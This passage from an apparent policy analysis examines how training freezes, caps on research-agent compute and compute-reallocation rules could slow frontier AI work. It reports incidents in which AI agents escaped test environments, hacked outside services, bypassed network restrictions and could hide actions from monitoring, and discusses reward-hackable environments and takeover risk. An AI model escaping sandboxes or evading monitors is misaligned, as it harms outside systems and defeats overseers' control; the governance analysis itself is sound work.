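| Fixes a bug in a customer's app | Outside AI R&D | The logs may look much like those of the previous job |
| Writes a safety test | Build | The same test may help improve a model's capability |
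| Speeds up the software that serves customers | Run | Research agents become cheaper too |
| Solves a research problem as a reinforcement learning task | Run | The work is both a rollout and research |

The last case would let a developer avoid a cap without falsifying anything. The developer could give a model real research problems as training tasks, use the scored attempts to update the weights and keep the best solutions. The compute would appear in its records as training. Such training would be harder to justify during a training freeze, but under a cap alone a regulator would have to decide whether a rollout that produces useful solutions counts as agent work.

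Each job therefore needs at least two labels, one for the activity and one for the system or product it serves. A regulator could require developers to assign both when a person launches an agent, and to apply them to every subagent. Long sessions would need new labels when the work changes, because a researcher may ask the same agent to fix an app and then a training script. A researcher could also run an agent through an ordinary customer account, where its compute could be recorded as external inference, so the cap would depend on auditing those records too.

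In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose that companies use AI classifiers for much of this sorting. One classifier would label the jobs that staff and agents submit to a computing cluster, and another would read the logs of internal agents and chats. The results would show how many FLOP go to each stage of training and to evaluation, experiments, internal inference and outside customers. Comparing internal with external inference helps separate automation from growth, because a company that doubles in size will probably use more of both. The researchers rate this metric as moderately to highly feasible, since companies already track compute closely to control costs.

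Another of their 14 metrics is the capital share, the cost of R&D compute divided by total R&D spending. It is easy to calculate from existing accounts but is a less direct measure of what agents do. A developer that spends $1 billion on staff and $3 billion on compute has a capital share of 75 percent. If it doubles its compute to run larger experiments, the share rises to 86 percent even if no agent does any more work. Other metrics track how researchers divide their time and which actions agents may take without human approval, such as starting a training run. An agent that chooses and launches large experiments may use little inference itself, so a list of permitted actions can reveal influence that a token count misses.

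Chan and colleagues warn that most of these metrics show automation only after it has happened, and that a company afraid of government intervention could understate them. Automation and progress may also diverge, because tasks that only people can do limit research output. Automating the last of those tasks could speed up research greatly while barely changing the metrics. Competitors could learn a lot about a company's resources and productivity from a breakdown of its compute, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect this data confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals.

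IFP's version of pacing would need an even finer classification. It proposes setting thresholds for the automated research activities most likely to pose severe risks, and encouraging companies that exceed them to move resources to safety research or to wider use of existing AI. A company could appear to make this shift by relabeling capability research as safety research.

### Many small jobs instead of one large run

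A large training run occupies reserved chips for weeks or months, while agents' work consists of far smaller pieces. Anthropic analyzed more than a billion agent decisions in August. If they all came from the 30,000 agents on its main platform, each agent made a decision about every 80 seconds. The company also flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, or one to two in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week. If the same 30,000 agents produced them all, the average transcript covers three to six minutes of work.

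Nobody could read every transcript, but a regulator can estimate totals from a sample, which is impossible with a single training run. If a tenth of a company's agent work is research, a random sample of 1,000 pieces of work will usually give that share to within two percentage points. The sample should favor jobs that use more compute. If OpenAI's spending follows the lognormal distribution assumed above, the heaviest tenth of users account for nearly three quarters of it, and a simple random sample of transcripts could easily miss much of their work.

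A larger sample doesn't correct a biased classifier. Suppose 5 percent of agent work is research, and the classifier misses a tenth of it while wrongly labeling 2 percent of other work as research. It will label 6.4 percent of all work as research, however large the sample. People would have to check some of its labels by hand to measure both error rates and adjust the result.

Small gaps in the records matter less for a cap than for a freeze. If a developer's logs omit 1 percent of its agents' work, the recorded total is 1 percent too low, whereas one hidden training run can produce the successor that a freeze was supposed to prevent. But a developer can exceed a cap gradually by recording ambiguous jobs as product work, and each choice may be defensible on its own.

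Physical inspection would help less here than it does with training. An inspector who can tell whether chips are training a model or running one would still need the developer's logs to tell whether customers or the developer's researchers are using the model. Anthropic already uses an automated monitor to check every action of its research and engineering agents before they carry it out, so it could also count and label their work at that point. However, it built the monitor to block dangerous actions, and a code change that looks harmless can be the kind of research a cap is meant to limit.

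## What happens to compute when one use is restricted

A rule that bars a developer from using its chips for one kind of work leaves them free for other work. A training freeze could therefore give research agents more compute, and a cap on agents' compute could free chips for a larger training run. Some workloads combine training and inference, so whether a rule covers them depends on how it defines those two terms.

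### Rollouts

Reinforcement learning (RL) counts as training, but much of its compute goes to inference. Each round has three steps:

1. The model attempts a set of tasks many times. These attempts are the rollouts, and generating them is inference. For a programming task, the model may also run code in a container, an isolated software environment.
2. A program or another model scores each rollout, for instance by testing whether the code works.
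3. The developer updates the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely, and the changed model starts the next round.

Developers rarely publish how RL compute divides between these steps, but a rough estimate is possible. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the model generates g tokens for every token it trains on, the share of operations that goes to rollouts is:

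2g / (2g + 6) = g / (g + 3)

When a model trains once on everything it generates (g = 1), rollouts account for 25 percent of operations. If the developer keeps only a quarter of the attempts (g = 4), the share is 57 percent. Rollouts take an even larger share of chip time, because utilization is usually lower during generation. If utilization is 10 percent during generation and 40 percent during updates, rollouts take 57 percent of chip time at g = 1 and 84 percent at g = 4.

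Safety monitoring requires additional inference. OpenAI now monitors all RL training that involves tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that this monitoring uses about 20 percent as much compute as the inference it monitors. If a cap on inference included monitoring, monitoring would use about a sixth of the permitted compute.

Rollouts can use a large amount of compute. Ord cites a report that xAI used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training on Grok 4, and estimates that the model's post-training took about 10^26 FLOP. If a quarter of that went to rollouts, they took 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Research agents would need 500 days to use as much at 5 × 10^22 FLOP a day, the low estimate for a research organization of 1,000 people. Whether a cap counts rollouts could therefore matter more than how high a regulator sets it.

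A freeze on large RL runs stops both the rollouts and the updates. A cap on research agents would normally affect neither, but a cap on all internal inference would restrict rollouts and so slow training.

### Synthetic data

If a developer generates and scores the attempts but postpones updating the model, it is producing synthetic data. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI may have trained its o3 model on data from many runs of the earlier o1. During a training freeze, a developer could generate and score attempts, store the results and train on them when the freeze ended.

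*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, lists this front-loading of data among the biggest weaknesses of a pause. The pause it describes is a strict one, in which all of a company's compute must serve outside customers. Front-loading is easier under an ordinary training freeze, because the developer can also run inference internally.

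The earlier example of a 10^26 FLOP run used 17 trillion tokens of training data. Generating that much text with a model of 100 billion active parameters takes about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which the example cluster of 100,000 chips could supply in about four days at 10 percent utilization. In a one-year freeze, the developer could generate more than 90 times as much and keep only the best. The quality of the data would limit the developer more than the quantity.

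The EU's counting rule adds the compute used to generate private synthetic data to the total for the model that trains on it. During a freeze, that model does not exist yet, so a regulator would have to log the data when the developer generates it and count the compute later.

Rollouts for reinforcement learning (RL) are harder to stockpile. Each round of training works best with attempts generated by the latest weights, and a frozen model can supply attempts for only the first round. But the developer's staff can use the freeze to prepare better tasks and scoring programs, which improve the first RL run after the freeze ends.

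A developer could also get around a restriction by training on data produced with compute that is counted as external inference. The AI Futures Project warns that an outside company could use the developer's model to generate synthetic data or rollouts and send back the filtered results, or that the developer could train on records of customers' use. The group suggests that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data and not to train on customer data or other data from external inference.

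### Experiments that agents launch

A research agent can start an experiment that uses far more compute than the agent itself does. An experiment on 100 H100 chips at 40 percent utilization uses about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP in a day, more than 400 times the 8 × 10^18 FLOP estimated for the median OpenAI researcher's daily agent use. A cap on agent compute covers only the agent's own use. A training freeze would probably cover neither the agent nor the experiment, since the experiment falls below even the 10^22 FLOP at which the draft treaty would start to require approval.

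Under a cap, a developer would have reason to use its permitted tokens for agents that design and launch large experiments. Such experiments are already becoming easier to run. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 and in August reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. The rise coincided with wider use of OpenAI's coding agent, but the company's available compute also grew, so the agent may account for only part of the increase.

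The table shows which measure covers each workload if the freeze applies to large training runs and the cap applies to research agents' inference.

| Workload | Covered by | What would change this |
|---|---|---|
| Weight updates in a large RL run | Freeze | An exemption for safety training |
| Rollouts in the same run | Freeze | A cap on all internal inference would cover them too |
| Rollouts in a large RL run that solve real research problems | Both, if the regulator counts them as agent work | Treating every rollout as training |
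| Synthetic data a developer generates for later training | Neither | A cap on all internal inference |
| Data or rollouts from an outside company | Neither | A ban on buying AI-generated data |
| An agent's work on a small experiment | Cap | An exemption for safety research |
| The small experiment itself | Neither | A much lower training threshold or a limit on all research compute |

### OpenAI's restrictions in summer 2026

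The best evidence on where compute goes after a restriction comes from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. On July 20, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training. It later restored the service with significant additional restrictions.

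OpenAI first restricted inference by pausing frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. RL training compute then fell sharply while teams moved their work into a more secure environment. Restricting inference can also limit training, because many RL tasks cannot continue if the model can't run code.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It fairly quickly restored a limited way to run code, then decided case by case which workloads could safely resume. The largest planned RL run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller-scale training and evaluations continued.

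A second restriction began on August 7, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. From then on, Astra had to run in higher-security research environments. In the following week, chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2 percent. OpenAI calculates that this increase offset about 85 percent of the fall.

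The company did not state Astra's share of the chips, but these three numbers imply it. If a is Astra's share before the restriction, then:

0.172 × (1 − a) = 0.85 × 0.592 × a

This gives a ≈ 0.25, so Astra had about a quarter of the allocation in the RL workloads that OpenAI analyzed. With the total before the restriction set at 100, the chips moved as follows:

| Model class | Before August 7 | The following week | Change |
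|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 25.5 | 10.4 | −15.1 |
| All others | 74.5 | 87.3 | +12.8 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 | −2.3 |

The restriction therefore cut Astra's chips by more than half but the total by only about 2 percent. OpenAI considers this consistent with researchers moving some training and experiments to other models, which also fits its staff's accounts.

The allocation does not measure how much research OpenAI lost. Researchers had presumably put the chips on Astra because they expected more from that work than from the alternatives. The allocation also includes chips that stand idle while a team reorganizes its work. OpenAI wrote that its new security requirements, which go beyond the Astra rule, had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

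Some of the increase might have happened without the Astra restriction. OpenAI didn't give exact dates for its two-week pause, but if the pause began soon after July 20, it ended only days before August 7. Other models may then have been regaining chips they had lost earlier. OpenAI's computing power was also growing. At the fourfold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimates for 2024 and 2025, a developer's computing power grows about 2.7 percent a week. If both classes would otherwise have grown at that rate, the shift offset about 70 percent of Astra's loss.

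The Astra work was also unusual in that most Astra-class RL experiments between July 20 and August 6, measured by chip allocation, tested improvements to safety and security. If the same was true just before August 7, some of this testing must have ended or moved in the following week, because less than half of Astra's allocation remained. OpenAI was moving safety work to the new environments first, so the drop may partly reflect tests that had finished.

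These figures cover one company and one week, and OpenAI collected them itself. The restriction was meant to improve security, and the company had no reason to stop researchers from using the chips for other models. A law meant to slow research might forbid this kind of substitution. The data also cover only RL workloads, so they show chips moving between models but could not show chips moving from RL to research agents, pre-training or customers.

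In the same period, the median OpenAI researcher's daily agent use rose from about $150 in July to more than $600 by mid-August. No evidence links this rise to the chips freed from training, but the rise shows that agent use can grow rapidly while frontier training is restricted.

The July restriction reduced total RL compute sharply because it affected a service that many training runs shared. The August restriction applied to one model class, and the total hardly changed. A rule that covers only the newest model may therefore do little to reduce total training compute.

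OpenAI also based its restrictions on what a run could do and how well its environment contained it, rather than on the run's size. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted the large RL run on August 28 but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on September 1. A freeze with a compute threshold would have stopped the large run and let the smaller ones continue.

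### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in training unreleased models on higher-risk reinforcement learning (RL) environments. These environments are the tasks and scoring programs that a model trains on. The pause came after Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Most RL had resumed by August 31, but some high-risk environments still needed a manual review, and others were waiting for an updated classifier that detects attempts to probe or escape the environment.

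*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes a pause in the training of unreleased models, which is broader than Anthropic's own account supports. Under the narrower pause in that account, Anthropic's chips could have continued training the same models on lower-risk tasks. Anthropic published no compute figures, so outsiders cannot tell how many chips the pause affected or whether total training fell.

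The company told Axios that it wanted time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the isolated environments where models work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was stopping development. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, welcomed the pauses in an interview with Nolan but called for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

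Earlier in the year, in April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production RL environments for about a month because it was creating new ones faster than its systems could check them. It rebuilt the software and the review process, and asked the owners of the environments to test and fix them. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and put them back only after repairs. The purpose was to make training safer, but better tasks can also make the next model more capable, and a training freeze would leave time for the same work.

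Anthropic also temporarily assigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and moved some researchers from pre-training or RL to safeguards and security. These moves affect substitution because researchers who stay in their teams can find new uses for idle chips much more easily than those who have moved to security work.

The closest example of halting a successor came later in the year. On November 30, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to better protect its weights and improve the model's alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay (StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Anthropic's IPO filing, reported in October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in pre-training a new base model (Hindustan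 Times, *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*, 2026). These may be the same delay.

*A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged Anthropic had continued smaller-scale internal research during the delay, which would make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time. The earlier estimates of stored progress give a similar result. At 14 to 15 ECI points a year, six weeks of normal progress are worth about 1.7 points. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling every year, research during the delay stores about 0.8 points, roughly half of the normal progress.

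Anthropic again reassigned staff at the same time. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and related work in recent months, mainly from the RL, pre-training and inference teams, and that the company was moving more than 100 others. These moves should reduce the progress stored up during the delay. The press reports do not cover what Anthropic did with the chips it had planned to use for pre-training. OpenAI's second pause, in September, was broader, covering internal inference as well as RL training, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

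### Where freed compute can go

A training freeze releases chips that research agents and experiments can use. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took about 10 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. If agents use another 10 percent and the developer gives them all the released compute, their compute doubles. If one percent more agent labor raises research effort by 0.1 percent, the transfer raises total effort by about 7 percent. The extra effort adds to the progress stored during the freeze, though the agents still run on the old model.

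If a frozen training run would have used 20 percent of a developer's compute and experiments use the other 80 percent, moving the freed chips to experiments increases experiment compute by a quarter. Researchers could then test more methods below the threshold, including methods for the large run they plan to start when the freeze ends.

The agent-compute cap has the reverse problem. Suppose a regulator cuts agents' compute by 90 percent, which frees 9 percent of R&D compute, and the developer adds all of it to final training runs. Those runs then have 1.9 times as much compute, enough to raise the next model's score by about 4 ECI points. Based on published estimates of how much a better model adds to agents' work, each unit of the agents' remaining compute then does 1.9 to 3.5 times as much work. This raises effective agent labor from 10 percent of its pre-cap level to between 19 and 35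 percent, and the developer's usual progress weakens the cap further.

Chips may be easier to move from training to inference than from inference to training. Ord notes that once a model is trained, a developer can use the same chips to run many copies of it. Big pre-training runs need large, centralized facilities, but inference does not. If a cap frees chips at scattered sites, they may therefore be of little use for pre-training, but they can still generate rollouts and synthetic data for a training run elsewhere.

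A developer could also sell the freed compute to customers or use it for safety research, the two main alternatives that the AI Futures Project considers. But neither a training freeze nor an agent-compute cap requires either use, and OpenAI observed that restricted compute "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses within the research enterprise". Combining the two measures would stop a developer from moving compute directly between large training runs and agents, but it could still move chips from both into experiments.

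## Rules that limit all research compute or the models used for research

A training freeze and an agent-compute cap both leave a developer free to run experiments, and a regulator has to decide which jobs count as training and which as agents' work. Other proposals avoid that decision by limiting all compute used to improve models or by restricting which models may be used for the research. The AI Futures Project published the most detailed set of these proposals in August 2026. It proposes that the US government start with the simplest rule, then move to rules that work better but take more preparation.

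### Reserving compute for customers

The simplest rule lets a company use its compute only to run models for outside customers. Training, experiments and internal agents all stop, and any spare chips stand idle. An auditor only has to check whether each job serves an outside customer. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could impose this rule with almost no preparation, but regards it as a stopgap. Staff could still work out ways to make inference cheaper, and safety research that needs chips would stop too. The group would like to allow some of that research, but auditors would then have to distinguish it from capability research.

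A less drastic version requires a company to spend at least 70 percent of its compute on external inference and at least 25 percent on safety research that it publishes. That leaves at most 5 percent for everything else. The company can divide this between training, experiments and agents as it likes, so nobody has to distinguish between those uses. By contrast, Epoch AI estimates that about 70 percent of OpenAI's spending in 2024 went to R&D compute and 30 percent to inference.

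Like an agent cap set as a share of compute, the 5 percent allows more compute as the company's total grows. If a company cuts its capability work from 60 percent of its compute to 5 percent and its total compute grows fourfold a year, capability work will have as much compute after about 21 months as it had before the cut. The AI Futures Project would therefore have the government measure models' capabilities, for instance with the ECI, and adjust the minimums.

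The immediate loss from a twelvefold cut in training compute is also smaller than it sounds. At 6.5 ECI points per natural-log unit, the next model would score about 16 points lower, a little more than a normal year's progress. Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the previous compute, so ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that US companies could give up a large share of their compute and lose less ground to competitors than expected. It estimates that China's developers are about six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not copy and learn from American models. The AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, which limits how long a US-only rule can last.

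Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), a newer proposal on the group's blog, drops the two minimums and caps capability research directly. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration driven by AI research on AI, by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable. The estimate is plausible. In their example, capability research uses 66 percent of a company's compute before the rule. Cutting training compute from 66 percent to 15 percent lowers capability by nearly 10 ECI points, or about eight months of normal progress, and slower research would add to the delay.

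### What auditors would count

Auditors would mainly count chip-hours. In the full version of the November proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe a database in which a company records the chip-hours of every workload, along with the type of work, the person or customer who ran it, the model and the data. The company then weights the hours by type of chip, and auditors check the totals before the company publishes them.

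Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version of this method. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company allowed 5 percent could use 11 percent without the auditors noticing. An error of that size matters less under a 15 percent cap.

The August proposal relies more on people. If penalties were harsh enough, staff interviews and whistleblower protections might suffice. The AI Futures Project would still prefer auditors who work inside the company with a privileged employee's access and check that compute reported as external inference serves outside customers.

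Accurate records of chip-hours can still understate the compute that contributes to the next model if the company trains on the output of external inference. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and serves customers with 70 of them. An outside firm uses 10 of those 70 units to generate and filter rollouts, then sells them back to the company. The records correctly show 70 units of external inference, but 15 units now contribute to the next model instead of the permitted 5. Training on customers' conversations has the same effect without any purchase. The group would forbid both, so auditors would have to trace the sources of training data as well as the use of chip-hours. Larsen and Dean's example disclosure instead shows how much customer compute produces output that the company trains on, and appears to count that compute toward capability research.

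### Using only older models for research

As an alternative to the two minimums, the AI Futures Project suggests allowing a model to help with AI research only after a set period, tentatively nine months, has passed since it finished training. The company could still use all of its compute and train as many successors as it liked.

At the recent pace of 15 ECI points a year, a nine-month-old model is about 11 points behind the newest. Based on published estimates of how much a better model adds to agents' work, agents using the older model do between a fifth and a thirtieth as much with the same compute. If the elasticity of substitution is 1, research effort falls by 16 to 29 percent when agents account for 10 percent of research spending, and by 57 to 82 percent when they account for half.

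The gap also widens when progress speeds up. If models gained 60 points a year, nine months would put research agents 45 points behind, and the same compute would do less than one eight-hundredth as much work even at the lower estimate. The rule therefore slows research only a little while agents are minor helpers, but a lot once they drive the research. A limit on research compute reduces experiments and training from the first day, however little the agents contribute. This fits the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model, in which the nine-month rule allows faster progress than the minimums at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones.

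This rule slows the loop by making each newly trained model wait nine months before it can help build the next one, so agents can pass on their improvements at most four times in three years. The group adds that the public would get each model before the company's own researchers could use it for AI research, which would give everyone else more time to respond. It also says the rule would postpone the moment when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals. People who doubt that AI will speed up research have less reason to object, because the rule changes little if they are right.

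Safety researchers would also have to work with older AI assistants. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. Dropping the monitoring exemption would be especially harmful, because nine-month-old models might then have to monitor the newest ones.

Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that enforcement still depends on compute records. A company can get around almost any restriction on research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. A small amount of hidden compute is enough to get around the nine-month rule, because one hidden unit running the newest model does as much agent work as 5 to 29 permitted units. Auditors would also need to know when a model's nine months start. If a developer could keep fine-tuning an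 old model without restarting the nine months, the result could still count as old while being much closer to a new model.

### Capping training and running speed together

Anthony Aguirre proposes two fixed limits in *How to not build AGI*, part of *Keep the Future Human*. Governments would forbid any AI output that took a total of more than 10^27 FLOP to produce, and any AI system that runs faster than 10^20 FLOP per second. The second limit covers a system of connected models and software, so it can apply to a group of agents working together. Aguirre wants limits that leave little room for interpretation, and he argues that only a handful of large companies would need to cooperate to check them. Chips could enforce part of the speed limit if each one connected only to a fixed list of others, which would restrict cluster size.

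The speed limit is far above what research agents appear to use now. The 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main platform would need about 6 × 10^17 FLOP per second if each generated 100 tokens a second on a model with 100 billion active parameters. That is less than 1 percent of the limit and below the 10^18 FLOP per second at which Aguirre would require companies to report their use.

Aguirre's limit on total compute also covers research agents. Keep the Future Human's appendixes define the total for an output as the compute used to train the model plus every earlier computation that could have changed the output. The count goes back through earlier AI outputs to the last point where a person significantly changed the input, so when agents build on one another's results without such a change, their compute counts toward the same limit. If training took half of the 10^27 FLOP limit, a system running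 at the maximum speed would use the rest in 58 days. At the speed estimated for Anthropic's agents, this would take 26 years.

Aguirre's two limits would therefore barely affect current research agents, including those doing safety work. He intends them to prevent runaway superintelligence, and a regulator that wanted to slow research now would have to set much lower limits. He also expects the limits to become harder to maintain, because faster chips would bring ever smaller clusters under the rules, and better algorithms might require lower limits or make compute a poor measure of danger.

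### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI briefly applied a version of both measures to itself. On September 20, during a training exercise that was supposed to run offline, an agent got around the network restrictions and sent requests to an outside chatbot. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that the automatic shutdown did not work and that staff stopped the test two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI stopped the affected run and later paused "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly) for our most capable models". To end the pause, it required proof that it had closed the gap and further attempts to break its own defenses.

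OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference of its frontier models on October 1, 11 days after the incident, according to The Tribune. The broader pause began after the incident, so it probably lasted less than 11 days. At the usual pace, 11 days of progress amounts to less than half an ECI point.

The wording leaves the scope unclear. If "with tool-use" applies to training as well as inference, pre-training could have continued, because it needs no tools. Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not say which other models the pause affected, or whether it covered only tools with internet access. Less capable models seem to have stayed available, so researchers could have moved work to them, as they did in August. OpenAI published no compute figures for this pause to show whether they did.

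Agents also had to keep working on security. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI tested the repaired environments by having teams of agents try to escape from them, and that the agents found previously unknown flaws. A strict ban on internal agents would have forbidden these tests, which OpenAI had made a condition for lifting the pause. On October 22, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research said that their pilot review earlier in the year had found several other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

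### One company under five rules

A hypothetical company with 100 units of compute shows how the rules differ. It uses 60 units for capability research: 10 for training successors, 40 for experiments and 10 for research agents. Safety research gets 10 units, 5 of them for agents, and customers get the remaining 30. The training freeze stops successor runs, while the agent cap cuts the compute of all research agents, including those doing safety research, by 80 percent. The company moves any compute a rule frees to capability work the rule still allows.

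| Use | Before | Training freeze | Agent cap | Both | 70/25/5 | Nine-month rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Training successors | 10 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Capability experiments | 40 | 50 | 40 | 62 | 3 | 40 |
| Capability agents | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 10, on older models |
| Safety research | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 25 | 10, with older assistants |

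Under the freeze, the company has no successor but has a quarter more compute for experiments, and it can use what it learns when training resumes. Under the agent cap, it can more than double the compute of its next training run, which adds about 5 ECI points. The total compute for capability research rises from 60 to 64 units under the cap, because the cap also frees 4 units that safety agents were using and the company has no reason to keep them in safety research. Combining the two measures prevents the successor and most of the agent work but still leaves 64 units for capability research, almost all of them in experiments.

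Only the 70/25/5 rule cuts capability research sharply, to 5 units. If the company uses 1 of them for training, its next model loses about 15 points compared with a run at the old size. It could put all 5 into training and lose only 4.5 points, but then it would have no compute to search for better methods. Customers get more than twice as much compute as before. If they don't want it, the chips sit idle or go to safety research.

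The nine-month rule doesn't free any compute for the company to put into a larger training run. Capability agents keep their 10 units, but do only as much work as 0.3 to 1.9 units would on the newest model. In the first months this resembles the agent cap, which leaves 2 units. But a fixed cap allows more work with every new model, while the nine-month rule always keeps agents behind by the same length of time.

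The outcome depends on the assumption that the company shifts everything to capability research. A cautious company might give the freed units to safety instead, which each of the first three rules would allow but not require.

### Making room for safety research

Slowing AI development is meant to give safety research time to catch up, so a rule that slows both equally achieves less than it appears to. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, lists this as one of the difficulties of restraint. The simplest rules forbid almost everything, including alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as intended). Carlsmith expects AI systems to do much of that research because human researchers are too few and too slow. A limit on AI agents could therefore remove much of the benefit of the extra time.

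A cap on agents' compute may even reduce safety research more than capability research. In Anthropic's sample week, safety's share of the compute for AI-driven research was about twice its share of all research compute. If that is typical, safety research relies on agents more than other research does, so an equal percentage cut in agents' compute would remove a larger fraction of safety's total compute.

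An exemption for safety research would be hard to enforce because many experiments advance both safety and capabilities. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, also makes it a better product and a better research agent. A company also knows far more about its work than an auditor does, so capabilities research labeled as safety research would be hard to detect.

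The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the research they do with their safety compute allocation. A company that used this allocation for capability research would pay for all the compute and share the results with every competitor. Auditors would mostly have to check that the company had published its work, which is much easier than judging the work's purpose.

But publication can also make safety research worse. To keep its methods secret, a company might test safety techniques on old code and public models instead of the systems it actually uses, and the findings might not apply to those systems. The group therefore proposes exceptions for code that would reveal a model's design. Researchers could ask auditors to allow further omissions, but auditors would require them to publish any capability progress. The group would start with a minimum of 5 percent, low enough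 to be tolerable even if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and raise it toward 25 percent only if the system worked.

Capabilities would still advance somewhat. In its forecasts, the AI Futures Project assumes that the 25 percent for safety advances capabilities as much as another 5 percent spent on capability research would, which doubles the effective allowance from 5 percent to 10. The published results would also reach Chinese companies and anyone else who wanted them. The group accepts this for safety work but is less willing to have the United States alone publish all of its AI research.

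A minimum also doesn't guarantee useful research. A quarter of OpenAI's planned compute budget for 2026 would be $12.5 billion, and nobody has shown that safety researchers could spend that much well. The group would let companies donate compute to outside safety nonprofits. It also considers an alternative to publication, in which auditors would check the purpose of the work and estimate how much the company would gain from using any capability findings in its models. This would keep the research closer to real systems but require the kind of judgment that publication avoids.

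During its August restrictions, OpenAI protected safety work by moving it to the more secure environments first. This approach needs no permanent exemption for safety work, and a project mislabeled as safety work gains only a few weeks. But it works only for restrictions that a company plans to lift, and OpenAI itself decided what counted as safety.

Extra compute for safety research could come from customers instead of capability research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares the two sources in an economic model. Taking compute from capability research gives safety research more time, but it also delays the benefits of better models. If those benefits are large enough, it is better to take the compute only from customers. If they are smaller, it is better to take some from capability research as well. In the model, taking compute from customers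 early on for extra safety research reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the starting probability is lower. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research comes within one percentage point of these results.

That challenges the 70/25/5 rule, which moves compute from research to customers. At the invented company, Gan's approach would move some of the customers' 30 units to safety and leave the 60 units for capability research unchanged. The result depends on the assumption that more safety compute reliably reduces danger, and the starting probabilities are also assumptions. If safety research mainly needs time, such as time to observe how new models behave in use, more compute cannot replace a slower pace.

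### Setting limits on risk

The AI Futures Project thinks fixed shares and age limits would be worse than good risk assessments. A constant share adds most of its extra time at fairly low capability levels, while the group worries most about the later stages, when models are more dangerous but can also do more useful safety research. The nine-month rule does better, but the group thinks it has the same weakness. Both rules also apply in the same way to a company whose model is misaligned. That company should stop using the model altogether, but a rule that only slows research does not require this.

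Under the group's preferred system, several independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the probability that a company causes a catastrophe in a coming period. The government would set a maximum allowed probability, and companies could choose how to stay below it, for example by adopting a safer but less efficient training method or paying for more monitoring. A company that could show its next model was safe could train it without waiting.

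In the group's illustration, AI goes from automating all coding to surpassing top experts at nearly everything in 1.5 years if nobody slows it down, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Risk limits would reduce this to around 40 percent, which the group translates into about 1 percent a month for each of three companies. If r is the monthly risk per company and n the number of months, and the risks are independent, the total is:

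1 − (1 − r)^(3n)

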